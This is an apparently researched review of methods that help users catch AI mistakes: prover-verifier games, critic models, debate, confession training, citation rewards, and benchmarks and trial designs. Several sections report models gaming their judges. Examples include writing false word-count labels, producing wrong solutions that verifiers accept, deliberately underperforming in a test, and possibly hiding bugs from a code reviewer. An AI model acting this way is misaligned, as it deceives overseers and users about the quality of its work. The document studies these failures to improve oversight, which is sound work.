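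This training seems to require problems with known answers. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct, people's accuracy didn't reliably change. In another test, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot in later rounds. Both results come from pilot studies with design flaws, but the second suggests that mistakes that fool a small model can also fool people who are short of time.

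Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The reward favours an especially convincing rewrite only if the original answer was right. On school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues'. That figure may be unusually low because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. The translated solutions looked shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found more errors in them.

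Other research also tends to leave people out. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores a model's reasoning partly by whether a weaker model can take over halfway and finish it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most research on verifying models' outputs either uses the checks to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. The café owner might get a clear argument that the answer is 30 days and still misread the date on her notice.

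### Critics that point out flaws

A second model can shorten the user's search for mistakes by pointing out possible ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. Programmers planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the code, and could easily tell which ones had found the bug because they knew where it was. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF.

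CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than programmers who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. A longer list of problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by choosing among 28 candidate critiques and varying the bonus they gave to longer ones.

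Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews covered serious problems much more fully than reviews they wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. This is good evidence that a trained critic can help people find errors, although the code was short and the reviewers were experienced.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so only 6% of the time. The 24% is hard to interpret because it covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, so it reflects both CriticGPT's ability to find doubtful answers and the critique's effect on the rater. Some raters may also have believed in a problem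 that wasn't there.

Studies of critic models don't always count errors. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trained a critic to help another model revise its answers, then asked people which critiques they preferred and why. Preference results can also be confusing. According to the abstract of the CriticGPT paper, raters preferred the model's critiques of naturally occurring bugs to human critiques 63% of the time, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

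OpenAI has since put a more capable reviewer into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that it can read the whole code base and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making only if this sum is positive:

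P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a missed bug would waste 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a comment has probability p of being correct, it saves an average of 70p − 15 minutes, so the reviewer should make it when p is above about 21%. If the bug would waste ten hours, the threshold falls to about 2%.

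Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That suggests many comments were useful, but a programmer can follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and the figure doesn't count bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer code changes needed a later bug fix, which is what a user would want, but they give no numbers or comparison group. They warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee, much as Skitka's students relied on the absence of a computer alert.

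### Two models arguing

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Participants could question their advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had each person choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life, before and after reading a short exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5. The rows for right and wrong advisers combine Rahman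 and colleagues' detailed results.

| Study | Advice | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| – | One adviser, when right | 62% | 84% |
| – | One adviser, when wrong | 61% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

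Rahman and colleagues found that debate reduces both the harm from a bad adviser and the benefit of a good one. After a debate, people were right 33 percentage points more often than after hearing only a wrong adviser, but 14 points less often than after hearing only a right one. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do better with that adviser than with a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Each session also took about 11 minutes, so debate suits questions about a tax deadline or a medical decision better than everyday ones.

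Carro and colleagues' result is less secure than it looks. Their debate group started below the 50% that people would get by guessing, so some of the 16-point gain could have come from guessing again. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, and at that size 57.6% could easily be luck. The improvement on related questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was also well within what chance would produce, although Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over.

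In both experiments, one side always argued for the right answer. If the café owner's two models both believed in 60 days, one of them would have to argue for another figure, which might not be 30. A debate also doesn't teach people how to check a claim themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested more direct help, in which GPT-4 guided people's online research into its own claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help people who know that a system is usually, but not always, right.

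Debate can also supply the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If it sided with the solver six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

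Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained using the known answers. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because developers often want to train models on tasks without known answers.

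This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured long critiques. People might favour them too, since readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments trusted longer text more. No people judged these debates, and Carro and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that AI judges can stand in for them. In those results, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance.

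### Separate reports of a model's own faults

A model may have information about its own work that no outside critic has. If the café owner's agent couldn't open the file for June, it could report the gap, but a reward for impressive reports discourages it from doing so. Suppose graders give 0.8 to a report that looks complete and 0.3 to one that admits the gap. A 0.2 bonus for honesty wouldn't be enough, because admitting the gap would score 0.5 and hiding it would still score 0.8.

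OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this. After the main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. The agent would keep its 0.8 even if it confessed that June was missing.

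OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of violations it hid is higher and depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

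One experiment shows the value of the separate reward. OpenAI asked a model to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and used a weak judge that was bad at counting to score them. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length, and the judge increasingly accepted these false labels. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

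*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it can expect more reward from cheating. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily confirm it. If a false confession convinces the judge half the time and an honest one does so more often, the model can expect more reward from confessing honestly.

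The argument is weaker when a confession reports no problems. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that if a model says its work is fine, checking that statement is as hard as checking the work. A judge that can't find a mistake may reward the model for saying there is none. If a model can learn which mistakes the judge will miss, it can confess only the ones the judge would catch.

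Confessions also do little about mistakes that the model doesn't know it has made. OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it was nearly always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its error. Confessions therefore work much better for the missing file than for the wrong deadline, because a model that believed in the 60-day limit would have nothing to confess, though it might mention some uncertainty.

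In later tests with an improved version, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to state plainly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. Before training, it more often said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to underperform on purpose. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Much of the overall improvement could come from more thorough reports rather than a greater willingness to admit faults.

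Other researchers have trained self-reports differently. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an add-on that developers switch off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't make that work worse. The paper also describes a study by Li and colleagues in which training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions made them more likely to admit to hidden goals that researchers had given them.

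OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring models, and its tests measured the reports but not how people use them. A user sees a confession only if the developer requests and displays it. Participants in a study by Palod and colleagues rated one-sided arguments more helpful than full reasoning traces, so users might also dislike confessions that could help them.

### Changing an answer for the right reason

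Current models differ widely in how easily they drop a right answer or correct a wrong one under pressure. To train a model to keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones, a developer needs conversations in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

| Model's first answer | User's objection | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (wrong) | The tax office's page gives 30 | Change to 30 and say what was wrong |
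| 60 days (wrong) | "I'm sure it's less than that" | Look for the rule, then correct the answer |
| 30 days (right) | A page about a different procedure gives 60 | Keep 30 and explain the difference |
| 30 days (right) | "A friend of mine had 60" | Keep 30 and show where it comes from |

The share of training objections that are true matters as much as the reward. Suppose the model earns a point whenever its final answer is right, and every true objection names the right answer. If 80% of the objections are true and the model can't tell which, it scores 80% by always giving way and 20% by never giving way, so it learns to capitulate. If only 20% are true, it learns to be stubborn.

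A model can do better by checking the evidence for an objection than by always or never changing its answer. Suppose 90% of the true objections come with a page that supports them, and so do 10% of the false ones. A model that changes its answer only when the page supports the user will be right 90% of the time, regardless of how many objections are true. But if more than 90% of the objections are true, always changing its answer would make it right more often, and if fewer than 10% are, never changing it would. The developer also has to make sure that angry users in the training data are right no more often than polite ones. Otherwise, the model could learn to judge an objection by its tone.

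Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested a similar policy as a fixed rule, without training the model. The system adds the rule to a very small Qwen model and records the model's answers. It accepts a correction if the model's confidence in the recorded answer is below 0.75, or if a collection of documents supports the user. For example, a user can't change an answer held with 0.9 confidence unless a document supports the correction.

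The system accepted 44% of true corrections to its recorded answers and 15% of false ones. The rule distinguished between the two (d' of about 0.9, counting accepted true corrections as hits), but the system still rejected more than half of the true corrections. Across all corrections, it accepted 87.5% of true ones and 42% of false ones, but these figures include facts it had no record of, where it accepts whatever the user says. The rule also makes the system give up a weakly held answer even when its own documents contradict the user.

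One part of the design would help a user directly. The system says "I was wrong" about an earlier answer only when it has changed its record, and this held in every case. Most of the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested apologized almost as readily when they kept a claim as when they changed it. However, when Cochinescu's system rejects a correction, it doesn't tell the user, so she could leave the conversation believing that it had accepted her point.

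How well the rule works depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.41, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Asking the same question eight more times and counting how often the answers agreed worked better, with an AUC of 0.66. These results cover only 60 facts, and nobody has tested whether the system helps people correct mistakes.

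### Rewarding citations that support the claim

Training a model to cite sources requires a judge, human or automated, to open each cited page and decide whether it supports the claim. The developer also has to decide how to score claims without a citation. Suppose a supporting citation earns 1 point, an unsupporting one loses 3 and a claim with no citation scores 0. As with "I don't know" answers, the model would then score best by adding a citation only when it is more than 75% sure that the page supports the claim. It would leave its most doubtful claims uncited, and the café owner couldn't tell them from claims too obvious to need a citation.

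A small change would fix this. If a model loses 1 point for silently leaving out a citation but loses nothing for saying "I found no source for this", its best choice when it is less than 75% sure is to admit that it has no source. The café owner would then know that she had to look up the 60 days herself.

The reward would have to favour suitable sources, because a forum post that gives 60 days does support the wrong answer. A model could also score well by making only vague claims that almost any page supports, or by copying sentences that don't answer the question, as some search engines seemed to do in Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 study.

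Cochinescu notes that earlier methods make models cite sources, repair unsupported claims afterwards or check for support while writing, but don't limit how confidently a model states a weakly supported claim. His own system did this by hedging anything it had inferred or taken from the user, but the benefit of tracking where claims came from missed the target he had set in advance. Kim and colleagues showed that links can help people reject wrong answers, but they didn't compare a model before and after citation training, so it remains uncertain whether such training helps users.

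### Learning to look checkable

The false "(12)" labels are a simple example of a model learning to make its work look checkable. They seem to help a reader verify a letter's word counts, but a reader who trusted them would be less likely to count. A model could mislead readers in the same way by listing tests it never ran or linking to a real page that doesn't contain the claim.

A verifier that performs well on ordinary mistakes can still be easy to exploit. Suppose it accepts 5% of wrong solutions. If a model tries 20 different wrong solutions, and the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the accepted solution again, so the verifier's error rate on the solutions it sees goes up. To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on the model's latest attempts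 to fool it. In their tests, that made it harder to fool, but they couldn't show that it would catch every possible trick.

Developers can make such tricks less rewarding by giving the judge the files, pages and test results instead of the model's account of them. They can also keep one checker out of training, so that the model never learns what that checker misses. Trębacz and colleagues partly do this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They designed the reviewer that programmers see differently from the checks used to train Codex. But the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so its reviews may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

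To look for signs that Codex is learning to get past its reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues compare the reviewer's comments on code from Codex and from people. Programmers made a change after 46% of the comments on Codex's code and 53% of those on human code, rates that Trębacz and colleagues consider similar. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. Codex's bugs may be harder to find, or the model may be slow to recognize the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Comment counts can't show whether Codex is learning to get past the reviewer, because the reviewer would make fewer comments if the code were better or if its bugs were better hidden.

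## How can one test whether a model helps its users correct it?

A test needs a standard to measure the model against. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models that affect whether users can catch mistakes, and EU law adds requirements for some AI systems.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which contains its rules, around five values on 29 October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of the values bear directly on catching mistakes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, honesty and transparency, requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. The other, facilitating human agency, means improving people's ability to understand things, make their own choices and act on them.

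日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes some of the Model Spec's detailed rules. If a user wants to learn a skill but asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose, without lecturing her. It should also apply corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them.

Another new rule requires models to support human oversight and correction, and to treat their own judgement as fallible even when they are certain. But this rule is about people with the authority to monitor the system, change it or shut it down. A café owner who disputes a date has no such authority and has to rely mainly on the rules about honesty and agency.

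Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Such examples would also make poor tests, because almost any model would pass them.

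Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes admitting uncertainty and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to foster independent thinking over reliance on Claude, but accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

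Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It would not normally cover a general chatbot answering a question about a tax deadline.

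Researchers can test some of these rules without users. They can measure calibration on questions with known answers, compare an agent's report with the log of what it did, or correct a model and see whether it repeats the mistake in a new conversation. But they can't tell from a model's text whether it strengthens anyone's ability to think independently. Testing awareness of automation bias also requires users, and it would still be a weak test, since Skitka's students made about as many errors when told to verify every instruction as when they weren't.

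### Grading the model's replies

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six behaviours they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
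| Avoid value manipulation | A decision that sets an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, against money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph that contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request that the model make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the model become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

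GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers then selected 500 varied messages from the best 2,000. Another model, o3, graded each reply by starting at 10 points and deducting points for each fault. For example, a reply to a student who asked for guidance lost 7 points if it gave the final answer and 4 if it asked no guiding questions.

To check the grader, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 predicts fairly well what people will think of a reply, but this check doesn't show whether it can predict how the reply will affect someone who relies on it.

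Newer models were not consistently better. Four of the latest scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but Claude 4 models scored only 12–24%. Clarifying questions matter most for the café owner, because a model that asked which tax she meant might not have given her the wrong limit.

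The test of correcting misinformation is less relevant than it sounds, because the false claim comes from the user. Most developers' models typically neither mentioned the claim nor repeated it. None of the six tests measures whether someone finds a mistake the model has made. In the learning test, people explicitly ask not to be given the answer, whereas the café owner just wants the date. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from training models to maximize the scores, and suggest randomized trials to find out what effects the behaviours have.

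Newer benchmarks have the same limitation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that models did worst on cognition and judgement and on agency and purpose. They passed only 36.7% of tests for avoiding excessive flattery and 1.7% of tests for avoiding inviting the user to continue the conversation. A closing offer to draft the café owner's objection might well keep her from checking the deadline, but grading the reply alone can't show whether it does.

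*WildSEEK* (2026) assesses overreliance by checking whether replies that give guidance include appropriate disclaimers and referrals to professionals. This measures one possible remedy for overreliance rather than overreliance itself. The remedy is weak, since general warnings have done little to help people spot particular errors, yet a grader might give a high score to a model that ended every piece of advice with the same warning.

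Similarly, a model can teach without the user learning. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, cites an analysis of 250,000 real conversations, in two-thirds of which Claude actively taught the user. The analysis does not show whether people understood more afterwards or had just let Claude think for them.

### Counting what users catch

Suppose a developer has trained a new version of a model to state its doubts and link to the right line of a source. To test whether this helps users correct the model, researchers could randomly assign people to use the old or new version for several weeks on realistic tasks, such as drafting objections to tax assessments. Participants could search elsewhere, question the model and flag any answer they thought was wrong. Their pay would depend on the quality of the finished work, so that missing an error would cost them money.

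Researchers often plant errors by secretly instructing a model to give a wrong answer, as Shaw and Nave did. That would spoil this test, because a model told to say 60 days may not hedge as it would if it were guessing, and it may defend the answer because of the instruction. A better test would use questions that both versions get wrong on their own, mixed with questions they get right so that errors appear as often as users would normally encounter them. If the models are wrong 5% of the time, finding 50 such questions means checking the answers to at least 1,000. The researchers would also have to correct every mistake before participants left the study.

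Testers would need to record false alarms (right answers that users reject) as well as misses (wrong answers that they accept). Suppose users miss 60% of wrong answers with the old version of a model and 50% with the new one. If they still reject 5% of right answers, they have become better at telling wrong answers from right ones. If that false alarm rate rises to 8%, their sensitivity (d') is about 1.4 with both versions, so the new one has only made them warier. In that case, if 5% of answers are wrong, users would catch 0.5 more errors per 100 answers and raise about three more false alarms.

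Checking time shows how much of users' time the improvement takes. A browser extension could record which pages people open and how long they spend on them, though it would miss a phone call to a bookkeeper. Researchers have to count escaped errors in the finished letters, not in the chats. If users flag half of the wrong answers, but a fifth of the flagged mistakes still reach the letter because the model defended them or the user forgot to change her draft, 60% of the errors escape, including the half that users never flagged.

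People would take an unaided test before the study begins and another a few weeks after they stop using the model. The second test would use new notices, with new mistakes in advice that appears to come from a person. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which proposes measuring whether repeated AI support leaves people more or less able to act alone, also notes the need for baselines. Random assignment would provide the comparison group that the MIT team's four-week study lacked, and a third group working without AI would show whether both versions had weakened people's skills.

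The unaided test should have two parts. The first would measure whether people have kept the habit of checking, by including rare mistakes without warning them. The second would measure whether people can still find mistakes, by telling them that there are some and paying them for those they find.

### How many people would it take?

To detect a fall in the miss rate from 60% to 50%, researchers can start with the usual formula for comparing two percentages:

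n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is the number of wrong answers that each group must encounter. Right answers don't count, because they contain no error to miss. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, each group needs 7,700 answers to encounter 385 wrong ones.

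The formula also assumes that every wrong answer gives independent information. But some people check almost everything and others almost nothing, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, so ten errors shown to one person give less information than ten errors shown to ten people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each person encounters and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. The table assumes that ρ is 0.2 and that each person reads 40 answers at two minutes each.

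| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors per person | People per group | Answers in both groups | Participants' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 93 | 7,440 | 248 hours |
| 10% | 4 | 154 | 12,320 | 411 hours |
| 5% | 2 | 231 | 18,480 | 616 hours |
| 1% | 0.4 | 963 | 77,040 | 2,568 hours |

Rare errors make the study expensive because researchers must also pay people to read all the right answers. Planting errors in half of the answers would take 60% less time than planting them in 5%, but people miss fewer errors when errors are common, so the result might not apply to ordinary use. Giving each person 200 answers, with 5% of them wrong, would reduce the number of people needed to 108 per group, but they would read more than twice as many answers in total.

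Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would require about 1,530 wrong answers per group, four times as many, before allowing for differences between people.

Some recruits also drop out or fail attention checks. In the MIT study, 67 of 105 recruits passed the checks and completed every session. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 362 people per group to end up with 231. With 231 per group, they could detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation on the unaided test, but they could still miss a smaller loss of skill.

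A developer with millions of users could collect 77,040 answers in a day, but it wouldn't know which were wrong without checking them. Deliberately giving wrong deadlines to people with real tax bills would be indefensible. The developer's logs would also leave out any checks users made elsewhere. It could instead randomly vary how the model presents its ordinary answers, have experts check a sample, and ask the users who received wrong answers what they did with them. Asking them would also give them a chance to fix the mistake.

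### Simulated users

A language model could play the user at much lower cost. HumanAgencyBench already simulates the user's opening message, and Sturgeon and colleagues suggest simulating longer conversations. Researchers could tell a model to act as a café owner with ten minutes to spare and little knowledge of tax law, let it question the assistant and open links, then count the errors in the letter it submits. They could then afford even a study with an error rate of 1%.

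Existing results give reason to doubt that simulated users would behave like people. Lijo's AI reviewers nearly always checked either every line or none. Chen and colleagues' AI overseers caught almost every bad recommendation, whereas people miss many errors even with the evidence in front of them. A simulated café owner might also know the tax rule that a real one doesn't, which would make the assistant look easier to correct than it is, or share the assistant's mistaken belief in 60 days, which would make the assistant look harder to correct.

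To validate simulated users, researchers would have to give people and simulations the same tasks. Matching people's average miss rate wouldn't be enough, because a developer could do that by telling the simulation to overlook 60% of errors. The simulation should also respond as people do when conditions change. For example, it should miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Like Shaw and Nave's participants, it should also reject more wrong answers when it has money at stake and gets feedback.

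If the simulation will be used to choose between two versions of a model, it must also pick the version that helps people more. Suppose researchers have ten pairs of versions, know from human trials which is better in each, and haven't used any of them to develop the simulation. Random guessing would get at least eight pairs right 5.5% of the time and at least nine right 1.1% of the time, so nine correct choices would be good evidence that the simulation can pick the better version, and eight would be borderline. At 616 hours each, the ten human trials would take 6,160 hours, and some would probably not show which version is better.

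If the simulation passed, a developer could use it to narrow down dozens of versions and run human trials on the best two or three. Using the simulation's results as a training reward would be riskier, because the model could learn to make its mistakes easier for the simulation to catch but no easier for people.
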